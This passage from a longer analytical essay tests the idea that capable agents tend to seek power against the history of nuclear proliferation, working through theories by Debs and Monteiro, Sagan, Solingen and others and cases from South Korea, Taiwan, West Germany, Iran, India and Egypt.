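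In November, Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported that the Japanese government was considering an exception that would let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency, while keeping its non-nuclear principles. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) reported that a senior official publicly supported the idea the same day. The idea goes back to 2010, when Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, said that a government might one day have to decide whether to let an American ship carrying nuclear weapons call at a Japanese port. Atsuko Higashino of the University of Tsukuba sees no need for a change, and in The Japan Times' *Deterrence can be enhanced without nonnuclear rule change, professor says* (2026) she argues for leaving the issue out of the revised documents.

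The proposed exception would apply to American weapons and leave the ban on a Japanese bomb in place. Japan would get more nuclear protection without controlling the weapons that provide it. Its own destructive capability, one of the three senses of power, would not change, but its leaders would hope to gain power in another sense, through more influence over China and North Korea.

### Whether latency is power-seeking

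The theorem that most goals favour keeping options open fits latency better than the bomb. A latent state can still choose whether to build, but a state that has built can seldom reverse that choice. Fuhrmann notes that South Africa is the only state to have fully dismantled bombs it made itself. A defender of instrumental convergence can therefore argue that Japan has kept the position from which it can do the most, and that the critic mistakes this for restraint because it doesn't involve a warhead. Since 33 countries have developed the technology and only ten have built usable weapons, this argument would remove many of the critic's examples.

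Some evidence supports this. Brazilian officials wrote in a secret 1978 document that latency increased the country's bargaining power, and Sweden called its policy of keeping the option open "freedom of action". But one part of Fuhrmann's theory does not fit the theorem well. It holds that deterrence by proliferation works better when a state has given up some of its freedom, for example by accepting inspections that would expose a rush to build the bomb. A state that kept every option open would frighten its rivals and might get less of what it wanted.

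The larger problem is that a defender can count both hedging and signing a treaty as power-seeking after the fact, and then the pursuit claim predicts nothing. The hedging account has to rule something out. If states develop fuel-cycle technology to keep the option of building a bomb, then threatened states should develop it more often than equally rich states that feel safe, and they should speed up when the danger grows. If the technology follows electricity demand instead, that counts against the account. Japan's record is mixed. It has spent heavily on reprocessing for decades, but it also imports nearly all its fuel and has long wanted to reuse its plutonium in reactors. In 2018, a year after North Korea fired missiles over Japanese territory, Japan's atomic energy commission promised to reduce the plutonium stock.

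The most damaging case would be a threatened state that let its capability lapse even though it could afford to keep it, nobody was forcing it to stop, and nobody had offered protection in return. Belgium closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, but it is a weak test because it was in NATO and no enemy had singled it out. Sweden comes closer. In 1970 it abandoned the last of its large heavy-water reactors before the plant had run on nuclear fuel, and by 1972 it had ended its remaining plutonium research. It built its power stations around a different type of reactor, which needed enriched uranium that at first came mostly from the United States.

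A defender of the convergence argument can answer that the heavy-water line had become expensive, that Swedish scientists kept their knowledge, and that Sweden still expected American help. These answers are reasonable, but a defender who gives them concedes that a capable and threatened state will give up an option when the disadvantages of keeping it seem to outweigh the benefits. Predicting what such a state will do therefore requires knowing how large those disadvantages are.

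## How adversaries and allies change the decision

Many of the disadvantages of building the bomb come from how other states react. An enemy may attack the programme, and an ally may withdraw its protection. Debs and Monteiro built a theory of nuclear proliferation around these reactions. They argue that earlier scholars looked either at why a state wants nuclear weapons or at how other states try to stop it, and that neither alone is enough to predict proliferation.

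In their theory, a state acquires the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the bomb would add more to its security than the programme costs. It has the opportunity if no adversary can credibly threaten to stop it by force.

### Threat, strength and protection

Both conditions depend on how serious a threat the state faces, how strong its conventional forces are compared with its adversaries', and how far it can rely on an ally.

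A country that faces no serious threat gains too little security from the bomb to justify building it. Debs and Monteiro think this is why most countries never tried. The same reasoning applies to Brazil, which could produce weapons-grade material by the 1980s but didn't build a bomb.

Conventional military strength reduces a state's need for nuclear weapons, and so its willingness to build them, but increases its opportunity, because attacking its programme would mean a destructive war. Weak states need the bomb more but are easier to stop. Debs and Monteiro accept that nuclear weapons may be weapons of the weak, but add that "the weak (and unprotected) cannot get them".

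A reliable ally gives a threatened state the security it would otherwise seek from a bomb, but any powerful ally also makes it riskier for an adversary to attack the state's nuclear programme. Protection that prevents such an attack without making the state feel safe therefore makes a bomb more likely.

| Situation of the state | Willing? | Has the opportunity? | Expected result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
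| No serious threat | No | Makes no difference | No bomb | Brazil |
| Serious threat, strong, no ally | Yes | Yes | Bomb | Soviet Union |
| Serious threat, weak, no ally | Yes | No | No bomb | Iraq |
| Serious threat, reliable ally | No | Makes no difference | No bomb | Japan |
| Serious threat, unreliable ally | Yes | Yes, unless the ally forces it to stop | Usually a bomb | Pakistan |

There are therefore two routes to the bomb. The Soviet Union took the first when it was threatened by a nuclear-armed United States. Some American officials wanted to attack before the Soviets could finish a bomb, but the Soviet Union was strong enough to inflict heavy losses in such a war. Pakistan took the second route in the 1980s, when it had some American protection and doubted that the protection would last.

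India also sought an ally before it tested a nuclear device. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, recounts that after China's 1964 test, India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, asked the superpowers for a nuclear guarantee. At the same time, he told India's chief nuclear scientist to shorten the time needed to make a nuclear explosive. Neither Shastri nor his successor, Indira Gandhi, got a satisfactory guarantee, and India tested a device in 1974.

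### A worked example

Suppose the bomb is worth 10 to a state and the programme costs 3. With probability p, an adversary attacks before the bomb is ready. The state then loses the benefit and suffers a further loss of 20. Compared with not building, building is worth:

10 × (1 − p) − 3 − 20p = 7 − 30p

Building is worthwhile only if 7 exceeds 30p, so p, the probability of attack, must be below about 0.23. If the state puts that probability at 0.4, building is worth −5 and the state should abstain.

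If an ally already meets four fifths of the state's need for security, the bomb would add only 2, which is less than the programme costs. Building it is then no longer worthwhile at any value of p, even zero.

If an ally meets only half of the state's need, the bomb's benefit is 5. Building is then worth 2 − 25p, so it is worthwhile only if the risk p is below 0.08. This is a much lower risk than the state would accept without the ally, but the ally may also reduce the risk, because the adversary may not want to fight it. If p falls from 0.4 to 0.05, building is worth 0.75, so a state that would have abstained alone builds when it has partial protection.

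### When an attack is credible

The adversary compares what it would lose in a war with what it would lose if the state got the bomb. If the bomb would mean a loss of 8, the adversary should attack when a war would mean a loss of 5 and accept the bomb when a war would mean a loss of 15. An ally can also prevent the attack by raising the adversary's losses in a war from 5 to 12.

If everyone knew these numbers, p would be close to either 1 or 0. A state facing near-certain attack would not start a programme, so its adversary would not have to bomb it or even threaten to. Debs and Monteiro think unspoken threats of this kind explain much of the slow spread of nuclear weapons. They may be right, but this is hard to check, because the evidence would be programmes that states never started for fear of attack.

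In practice p lies in between, since a state may hope to hide its programme or may misjudge how much its adversary fears a war. An attack may also delay the bomb without stopping it. If the attack prevents only half of the adversary's loss of 8, the adversary gains 4 but loses 5 in the war, so attacking no longer makes sense.

An adversary may be unsure whether a nuclear programme exists. If a programme would mean a loss of 8 and a war a loss of 5, the adversary should attack only if it thinks the probability of a programme is above 62.5 per cent. If a war would mean a loss of only 1, that threshold falls to 12.5 per cent. Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States was so much stronger than Iraq that it expected to lose little in a war, and it attacked on weak evidence of a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist.

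### What an ally can threaten or offer

An ally that opposes a state getting the bomb can use what Debs and Monteiro call sticks or carrots. The sticks are measures such as sanctions and inspections, backed by the threat to abandon the state altogether. The carrots are added protection, such as more troops, a public promise or sales of conventional weapons.

Building is worth 0.75 to the state whose ally meets half of its need. Suppose the ally then announces that it will leave if the state builds. By building, a weak state would lose protection worth 5, and its risk of attack would rise back to 0.4. It would end up 10 worse off than if it stayed under the ally's protection, so it gives up on building.

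A state with a strong army might face a risk of only 0.05 even without its ally. If it builds and the ally leaves, it still gains 0.5, so the ally's threat to leave fails. The ally has to offer something instead. If it raises its protection from 50% to 60% of what the state needs, the bomb's benefit falls to 4, building is worth −0.2, and the state stops.

Threats take fewer resources than troops and don't commit the ally to fighting another state's war. Debs and Monteiro therefore expect an ally to use threats wherever they work and to promise protection only to states that are too strong to coerce.

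States can exploit this. In 1974 Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that a country satisfied with its conventional weapons "would not hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme. Bhutto had started such a programme two years earlier and was trying to persuade the United States to resume arms sales to Pakistan. His remark fits the theory, but it was also a bargaining position, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had received the arms.

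### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea sought nuclear weapons when it began to doubt that the United States would defend it. In 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to do more for their own defence, and in 1971 about 20,000 American troops left the country. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme and negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant.

After India's test in 1974, American officials looked more closely at purchases like this one and worked out what Park was doing. They warned Seoul that the plant would endanger its whole relationship with the United States. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant early in 1976. When President Carter later planned to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, some South Korean politicians began to talk about a bomb again. Carter shelved the plan in 1979.

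Debs and Monteiro attribute the outcome to renewed American guarantees. But Seoul cancelled the plant under a threat, which it feared because it valued the guarantee. The case does not show that either the threat or the guarantees would have worked alone.

Taiwan began its own nuclear weapons effort soon after China's 1964 test. It bought a research reactor from Canada similar to the one India used to make plutonium. Under American pressure, its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised in 1976 that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel, but secret work continued in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

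By that time the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. It kept its influence because Taiwan was so much weaker than China that it could not risk losing the arms and informal support it still received. The theory's most distinctive prediction about allies is that a patron can offer less protection and still keep its influence if its ally is much weaker than the adversary, and Taiwan is the best example. The years of secret work after the 1976 promise also make it hard to believe that Taiwan's leaders had stopped wanting a bomb.

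South Korea's position in late 2026 is very different. North Korea has nuclear weapons, while the South is far richer and has better conventional forces. In August the United States and South Korea held a much reduced version of their main annual exercise, on President Trump's orders, according to *韓國民調： 65%支持擁核、近半認同李在明收回「這個」* (詹, 2026). A week later Gallup Korea published a poll of 1,001 adults, in which 65 per cent said South Korea should have nuclear weapons and 30 per cent said it should not.

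Support for a South Korean bomb crosses party lines. 김 (2026) reports in *우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성* that 78 per cent of those who support the conservative People Power Party were in favour, as were 60 per cent of those who support the governing Democratic Party. Overall support was 65 per cent, but only 39 per cent of respondents thought that North Korea might start a war, so at least 26 per cent wanted the bomb without expressing that fear. They may have been thinking of status, or of the possibility that the Americans will leave.

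The South Korean government has not followed public opinion. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026) that the government has repeatedly cited the threat of sanctions as its reason for not building nuclear weapons, and that President Lee Jae Myung still wants a Korean peninsula without them. South Korea does plan to build at least three nuclear-powered submarines, following an agreement between Lee and Trump in October 2025. The submarines will run on low-enriched uranium and carry conventional weapons. American voters seem to favour the same policy, since 58 per cent support the submarines and 71 per cent oppose a South Korean bomb, according to Yonhap's *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

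If Debs and Monteiro are right, an American threat to abandon South Korea should be less effective now than it was in 1976, because the South could defend itself better alone. Extra protection, or help with submarines, would matter more. But Seoul says it worries about sanctions, which can hurt a country that depends on exports however strong its army is. Solingen explains nuclear choices by whether a country's rulers depend on the world economy. She would also predict South Korea's restraint, so it does not favour either theory.

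One state's decision to acquire nuclear weapons could weaken another's restraint. Dang (2026) reports in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* that an American survey suggests support for nuclear weapons in South Korea or Japan could rise quickly if the other country acquired them first.

### West Germany

West Germany had a treaty guarantee, and American nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of American soldiers on its soil, but its leaders were still interested in a bomb. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy concludes from the West German case between 1954 and 1969 that a guarantee may not be enough to stop an ally from building one, and that the patron may also have to threaten to withdraw its protection. A threatened ally cannot be certain that its protector will stay, so it would like both the guarantee and the bomb. To make it choose, the patron has to make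 the guarantee conditional on not building.

Gerzhoy counts 27 states that the United States protected during the Cold War, 12 of which explored or pursued nuclear weapons (cited in Miller 2016, *Article Review 50*). Protection therefore often fails to remove the wish for a bomb. Measuring how much it reduces that wish would require comparing these 27 states with equally threatened states that had no protector.

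West Germany is also a difficult case for Debs and Monteiro's theory, as Miller points out. The United States shared West Germany's only serious threat, the Soviet Union, and had given West Germany perhaps the strongest commitment in American history. Their theory therefore implies that West Germany should have been unwilling to build a bomb. Debs and Monteiro could answer that West Germany's government doubted whether the commitment would last. That may be true, but one could say that almost any protected state that wants a bomb doubts its ally's commitment.

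Their theory does better at explaining why the United States put so much more pressure on West Germany than on France. The prospect of a West German bomb alarmed the Soviet Union so much that the United States feared being drawn into a war. The Soviet Union reacted less strongly to the prospect of a French bomb, and France built one.

American pressure alone did not settle the matter. West German interest revived when President Johnson dropped plans for a Multilateral Force, a nuclear fleet that NATO members would have run together. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, opposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because he feared it would leave Germany "boxed in". Payne (2026) recounts in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* that West Germany signed only after the election of September 1969 made Willy Brandt chancellor.

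Alexander Lanoszka is more sceptical about coercion. In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), he argues that American threats against allies mattered less than many scholars assume, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence does more to end a programme. In a 2020 H-Diplo roundtable on the book, Paul van Hooft also lists the claim that it is easier to deter an ally from starting a programme than to end one under way. Miller reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

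### Threatened sanctions

Miller argues that the poor record of economic sanctions against nuclear programmes is misleading. Suppose 20 states consider building a bomb, and the United States threatens all of them with sanctions. The 18 that depend on American trade or protection decide not to start, while the two that have little to lose go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. Counting only the imposed sanctions would suggest that sanctions never work, because it would leave out the 18 states that the threat deterred.

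*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by Nicholas Miller of Brown University, uses data on countries from 1950 to 2000 to test whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law. Since then, states that depend heavily on the United States have been less likely to start a programme, though sanctions have not halted programmes already under way. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

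Other things changed in the same years. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Julia Macdonald points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s and began to restrict what they sold. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to keep both sides' allies from getting the bomb. Both reviewers still find Miller's main conclusion convincing. Timing alone can't separate these causes, but the suppliers' restrictions applied to many buyers, so they do not easily explain why dependence on the United States in particular mattered.

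A threat also has to come with a believable promise, because a state will hold back only if it thinks doing so will spare it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argues that American conduct towards Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran has badly weakened that belief.

In the worked example, a 0.4 risk of attack made building worth −5 and abstaining worth 0, so the state abstained. If the state also expects a 0.3 probability of attack when it abstains, abstaining is worth −6, and building at −5 is the better choice. The adversary's threat no longer deters the state because abstaining now carries a risk of attack too, even though building is as dangerous as before.

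### Iraq and Iran

Iraq is the best evidence against Kenneth Waltz's 2003 claim that no country had stopped another that was determined to get the bomb. Iraq had serious enemies, no reliable protector and a government that badly wanted nuclear weapons, but it never got them.

Stopping Iraq's nuclear programme took a great deal of force. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq switched to secret uranium enrichment and put many more people to work on it. The raid took away one means of getting a bomb and probably made Saddam Hussein more determined to find another. The 1991 war, followed by years of inspections and sanctions, ended the programme. Inspectors found and destroyed the equipment that bombing had missed.

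Iran's nuclear programme has stopped and restarted more than once. Ayatollah Khomeini, who came to power in 1979, regarded nuclear weapons as contrary to Islam and cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear contracts. His government revived the programme during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. Farago attributes the revival to the experience of fighting an enemy that both superpowers helped and whose chemical attacks the rest of the world overlooked.

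When Debs and Monteiro published their book in 2016, Iran had recently accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. They took this as another case of a weak and isolated state giving way to the threat of force. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites over twelve days. The theory helps to explain the timing. In the previous year Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and crippled its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, so a war with Iran looked much less risky than before. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, except for one at Isfahan whose condition is unclear. Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing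 began that day.

Inspectors have still not seen the Isfahan enrichment plant, and Iran has not let them return to any of the bombed sites. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that the IAEA told its members in November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. A few days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

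Stephen reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. In early December its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Iranian experts would rebuild the damaged sites and that the country's leader had not authorised talks. His remarks, which were partly meant for foreign governments, appear in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

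So far Iran fits the prediction that a weak and unprotected state can't get the bomb. But its situation is closer to Iraq's after 1981 than to Iraq's after 1991. Its enemies have destroyed most of the equipment they knew about, and nobody outside Iran can check what is left. Without inspectors, a secret programme would be harder to find and therefore less risky. If Iran's leaders expect more attacks whatever they do, they also have less reason to hold back.

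### Doubts about the theory

Debs and Monteiro's theory is open to the same objection as T. V. Paul's, because a researcher could judge a state's threats and allies by whether it built a bomb. To guard against this, Monteiro and Debs wrote down rules for their 2014 article. For example, they decide which side a superpower was on by looking at the most recent crisis between the state and its adversary that involved the superpower.

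Fixed rules stop researchers from choosing the classifications that suit their argument, but they sometimes give strange results. For example, they classify the United States as an informal ally of Algeria's rival Morocco in 1993 because of how Algeria and Morocco had viewed American involvement in a crisis of 1975–76. The rules also leave some room for judgement. They determine whether a state had a nuclear-armed ally, but the second route to the bomb also depends on whether its leaders trusted that ally, which the rules don't determine.

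North Korea is a good test of how flexible the theory is. It is weaker than the United States and South Korea together, and Debs and Monteiro call its Chinese ally unreliable. They argue that it still managed to get nuclear weapons because it could do great damage to South Korea with conventional weapons, which deterred a preventive attack. This is plausible, and the Clinton administration did step back from a strike in 1994. But few people had predicted the outcome. Saunders mentions an article by Miller and Vipin Narang on why most theories of international relations failed to account for North Korea's success.

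The number of cases is also small. Debs and Monteiro's most striking finding is that no weak state without a nuclear-armed ally has ever got the bomb. Of all the states that explored getting one, about a third succeeded. If six weak states without such an ally had tried, each with a one in three chance of success for reasons unrelated to force, all six would still fail about 9 per cent of the time. The finding is therefore only suggestive. The histories of Iraq and Taiwan are better evidence than the count because they show how outside pressure stopped the work.

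The theory has most trouble explaining why some states never started a weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro themselves list Greece, Saudi Arabia, Spain and Turkey as countries that, according to existing theories, should at least have tried to build a bomb. Foreseeing an attack or a threat of abandonment isn't enough to explain their restraint, because Iraq and Taiwan could have foreseen the same and started anyway. Miller raises a similar problem for Gerzhoy's account. If patrons coerce their clients, why do clients start programmes at all? They may hope to keep the programme secret, or to trade it for more protection. West Germany may not have expected such pressure, because the United States had no reputation for enforcing restraint before the 1970s.

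A critic of instrumental convergence would most want to know about states that never sought nuclear weapons, because they are better evidence of indifference to power than states that sought them and had to stop.

### Motive and constraint

South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany all showed interest in nuclear weapons but went without them largely because of what other states would do. When the constraints loosened, the interest returned. South Korea's came back when American troops were due to leave, Taiwan's when it thought it could work unobserved, and West Germany's when the plan for a shared nuclear force collapsed. Governments that had never wanted the bomb would not have behaved like this, so the three states' restraint is compatible with a strong motive for power.

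These states may have wanted security more than power, since they lost interest in the bomb when they felt better protected. A defender of the pursuit claim can fairly treat an ally's protection as a substitute for the bomb here, because Debs and Monteiro specify in advance what the substitute is and how much of it a state needs. If a fully protected state with no other aims built a bomb, that would count against their theory.

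The same cases count against the pursuit claim as a forecast. Someone who predicted in 1965 that these three governments would get the bomb because it would be useful to them would have been wrong about all three. None of them had to change its basic goals to go without the bomb. West Germany has done so for 57 years since it signed the treaty, South Korea for 50 years since it cancelled the French plant, and Taiwan for 38 years since it closed its reactor.

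Constraint could last that long because other states could find out about the programmes, seriously harm a government that continued, and offer something to one that stopped. In Iran in late 2026, the inspectors are gone and the government has little reason to think restraint would keep it safe. This kind of constraint also wouldn't work on an agent too strong for anyone to threaten, as the Soviet Union nearly was when it built the bomb in the late 1940s.

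## Goals and values that weigh against the bomb

Some governments might have gone without nuclear weapons even if no enemy or ally had objected. The state in the earlier decision tree valued being armed at 1, being unarmed and at peace at 0.8, and being attacked at 0. It should build the bomb if the risk of being attacked for doing so is below one in five. A state that thinks nuclear weapons are shameful or a waste of money might value being armed at only 0.7. It shouldn't build the bomb even if there is no risk of attack. This second state's restraint counts against the pursuit claim, because its own goals explain why it doesn't build.

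### Sagan's three models

The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged the idea that threats explain nearly all nuclear choices. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, describes three explanations, which he calls models:

- In the security model, states build the bomb to counter foreign threats, and abstain if they face none or an ally protects them.
- In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians push for or against the bomb because of what it would do for their budgets, careers or votes.
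- In the norms model, a government builds or abstains because of what it believes a modern and respectable state does.

Sagan accepts that security concerns best explain why most of the states that sought the bomb did so. But he warns historians against inferring that a state was threatened just because it sought the bomb.

Sagan's main example of domestic politics is India, which did not test a device until ten years after China's first test. He argues that a frightened government would have rushed to build a bomb or consistently sought a protector, but Indian officials quarrelled instead. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and the plants to separate plutonium. Prime Minister Shastri thought a bomb too expensive but allowed a small project on nuclear explosives. Bhabha's successor,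 Vikram Sarabhai, opposed such explosives and stopped the project.

Scientists who wanted a test gained influence after Sarabhai died in 1971, and Indira Gandhi approved one in 1974. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and nobody asked the armed forces how a bomb would affect their plans. Gandhi's government was facing a recession, riots and a rail strike. Her public support rose by a third in the month after the test.

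Farago replies that growing danger settled the dispute. China threatened to open a second front during India's 1965 war with Pakistan, and the United States pressured India during the 1971 war. Farago's account explains well why India kept working towards a bomb, but Sagan's better explains why India tested one so hastily and then built so little.

Neither explanation attributes much of India's long delay to a dislike of power. If Sagan is right, Bhabha wanted a bigger nuclear establishment and Gandhi may have wanted to stay in office. The pursuit claim could then be true of the people inside a government even where it is false of the state as a whole.

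France is Sagan's example of a norm that favoured the bomb. Charles de Gaulle saw nuclear weapons as a sign that France was still a great power. When a strategist sent him a book on French nuclear doctrine, he answered that the only important question was "Will France remain France?" Sagan points out that Italy, Belgium, Norway and several other European countries faced much the same Soviet threat and did not build nuclear weapons. France secretly began its weapons research in December 1954, before the Suez crisis of 1956, although many accounts trace its decision to that crisis, in which American and Soviet pressure forced it to withdraw its troops from Egypt.

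A defender of the security model can point out that France had an earlier reason to doubt its ally. In the spring of 1954 the United States declined to send bombers to save a besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. But that doesn't explain why France's neighbours doubted the United States less than France did.

By the 1990s, prestige had become a reason not to have the bomb. Sagan credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with making a new nuclear state look like North Korea or Iraq instead of France, and thinks this helped persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory. A state that wants prestige can therefore have a reason to build the bomb in 1960 and a reason to renounce it in 1994, because the bomb's usefulness has changed even though the state's goals have not.

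### Norms as values and norms as costs

Maria Rost Rublee's book *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) distinguishes three ways a norm can restrain a state. Leaders may become persuaded that they don't want nuclear weapons. They may still want the weapons but conform to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Or they may identify with states they admire and copy them. Rublee applies these categories to several countries, including Japan, Sweden and Egypt.

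A critic of the pursuit claim needs cases of persuasion, because persuasion changes what leaders want. Under conformity, leaders abstain to win approval, much as they might abstain to avoid sanctions. Persuasion and conformity are hard to tell apart in practice, since a leader who abstains to win approval has every reason to claim a sincere objection.

Walsh (2001), in *Bombs Unbuilt*, found little evidence for norms of any kind. Most earlier research focused on states that built the bomb, so Walsh studied two that wanted it but never built it. He tested fifteen explanations on 78 decisions and outcomes in Australia and 54 in Egypt. Walsh argues that a norm can't explain restraint during the first thirty years of the nuclear age because none existed yet, and that the treaty later created the norm. A defender of norms could answer that people objected to the bomb on moral grounds long before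 governments agreed on a rule, as some Swedish Social Democrats did in the 1950s.

Explanations based on foreign threats also failed most of Walsh's tests. The most successful explanations concerned rivalries between government departments and the treaty's effects on who took part in a decision and when. The treaty occasionally helped supporters of the bomb by putting the question on the agenda when they were in the stronger position. The 132 observations are less evidence than they seem, since they come from only two countries and a government's earlier decisions influence its later ones.

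Iran is the strongest security-based reply to the norms model. Ayatollah Khomeini, who called the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki evil, cut back the nuclear programme even as tension with Iraq rose, but his government revived it during the war with Iraq. If Farago is right that the war was the reason, a sincere moral objection restrained Iran only until the danger became much greater.

### Coalitions that depend on the world economy

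In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, Etel Solingen (1994) explains restraint by what keeps a country's rulers in power. She contrasts two kinds of political coalition. One consists of exporters, large banks, skilled workers and finance officials, who gain from trade and foreign investment. The other consists of state enterprises, firms that compete with imports, and nationalist or religious movements, which favour self-sufficiency.

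Since the 1970s, governments that kept their nuclear intentions ambiguous have found it harder to get foreign capital and technology, so the first coalition has more to lose from a weapons programme. It also has a domestic reason to oppose one, because a large nuclear bureaucracy consumes public money and strengthens the coalition's political opponents. Solingen therefore argues that such coalitions see little benefit in having the nuclear option at all, and are not simply trading away their right to the bomb.

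Her account can explain why a state changes its policy while its enemies stay the same. But it is only weak evidence against power-seeking, because the rulers she describes still want to keep power at home. They avoid the bomb because trade and investment help them do that better.

India's 1998 nuclear tests fit Solingen's account better than Pakistan's do. In 1994 she had described India's Bharatiya Janata Party as hostile to foreign investment and in favour of deploying nuclear weapons. The party took office in March 1998 and tested weapons that May, as her account would suggest, although it continued to open the economy. Pakistan tested about two weeks later under Nawaz Sharif, whom she had described as a champion of free markets and foreign investment. His decision fits the security model much better than her account, because a hostile neighbour had just tested.

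Solingen calls her argument a pattern with exceptions, so one case doesn't refute it. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all built their export economies under American protection, so it's hard to tell whether economic openness discouraged them from building the bomb or protection made both openness and restraint possible.

### Leaders with different pasts

Leaders facing the same threats and economic interests might differ on whether to seek the bomb. Jacques Hymans argued in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that the leaders most likely to build it are "oppositional nationalists", who fear a foreign enemy and are intensely proud of their country. Fear makes the bomb seem urgent, and pride makes the leader confident that the country can build and manage it. Hymans thinks such leaders are rare, which would explain why few states have the bomb. He studied France, India, Australia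 and Argentina. By his account, Argentina's leaders were proud enough to want their own nuclear industry but did not see their neighbours as mortal enemies.

A security theorist would reply that Argentina's leaders were unafraid because nobody was threatening them. Comparing different leaders of the same country would help separate a leader's outlook from the country's situation.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) come closer to such a comparison in *When Leaders Matter*. They recorded which of 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 had once taken part in a rebellion against a state. Other things being equal, former rebels were about 6.4 times as likely as other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons (542 per cent more likely). If a leader who had never been a rebel had a one per cent chance of pursuing the bomb, a former rebel's chance would be about six per cent, so most former rebels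 would still not pursue it.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz expect former rebels to value national independence highly, to distrust foreign guarantees and to accept more risk. Mao Zedong is their clearest example. He complained in 1958 that other countries gave no weight to China's words because it did not have the bomb. Park Chung-hee, who started South Korea's programme, also counts as a former rebel because he had come to power in a coup.

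Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that the association between former rebel leaders and seeking nuclear weapons remained after they adjusted for civil war, the type of government and leaders who took office by irregular means. Without such adjustments, the association could arise because unstable, threatened countries both produce rebels and want nuclear weapons. It also remained when they used country fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between countries by comparing leaders of the same country at different times.

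Fixed effects cannot control for dangers that arise just as a leader takes power. A revolution may install a former rebel and frighten the neighbours in the same year, as Iran's did. Even so, this is the best statistical evidence that who governs matters. In the opening example, a leader who prizes independence might value an unarmed peace at 0.5 instead of 0.8, and would then accept up to a one-in-two risk of attack instead of one in five.

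The study does not identify any leader who refused a bomb that would have been worth having. It suggests that leaders weigh the same risks differently, perhaps partly because their beliefs differ. Fuhrmann and Horowitz think former rebels tend to underestimate the costs of a nuclear programme, which would be a mistaken belief rather than a difference in values.

### Egypt

The security model has difficulty explaining Egypt's nuclear restraint. Egypt fought Israel in 1956, 1967, 1969–70 and 1973, and Israel had nuclear weapons by the later wars. The Soviet Union armed Egypt for much of this time, but a rumour that it also promised nuclear protection remains unconfirmed. In *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen compares nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East and treats Egypt as the exception in a region where several states have sought the bomb.

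Egypt wanted nuclear weapons for a time. According to *Egypt's Nuclear Program* (Gregory 1995), it reportedly asked the Soviet Union for them in 1965 and China in 1967, and both refused. President Nasser's science adviser, Salah Hedayat, proposed a reactor to produce plutonium and a plant to separate it, with his own consulting firm in charge. Nasser reportedly approved but did little to push the plan through, and it failed amid infighting and a lack of money.

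Moral objections are unlikely to explain Egypt's restraint. Its government asked two foreign powers for nuclear weapons, so it had not ruled them out on principle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's country profile *Egypt* also records that Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s.

Egypt was also advanced enough to try to build a bomb. Walsh compares it with Pakistan, which decided in the early 1970s to build one. In 1973 Egypt had about half Pakistan's population but twice as many scientists and engineers in research, and it spent three times as much on research and development. A decade earlier it had put more than a thousand people to work on rockets. Walsh finds that a shortage of money could explain Egypt's restraint only from 1967 to 1973, a period when Nasser reportedly complained that a bomb would take half the national budget.

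Solingen's explanation concerns Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, who began opening Egypt's economy to foreign capital in 1974, a policy called *infitah*. That year, Egypt and Iran also proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Solingen thinks both were part of one strategy, which needed Western money and calmer relations with Egypt's neighbours.

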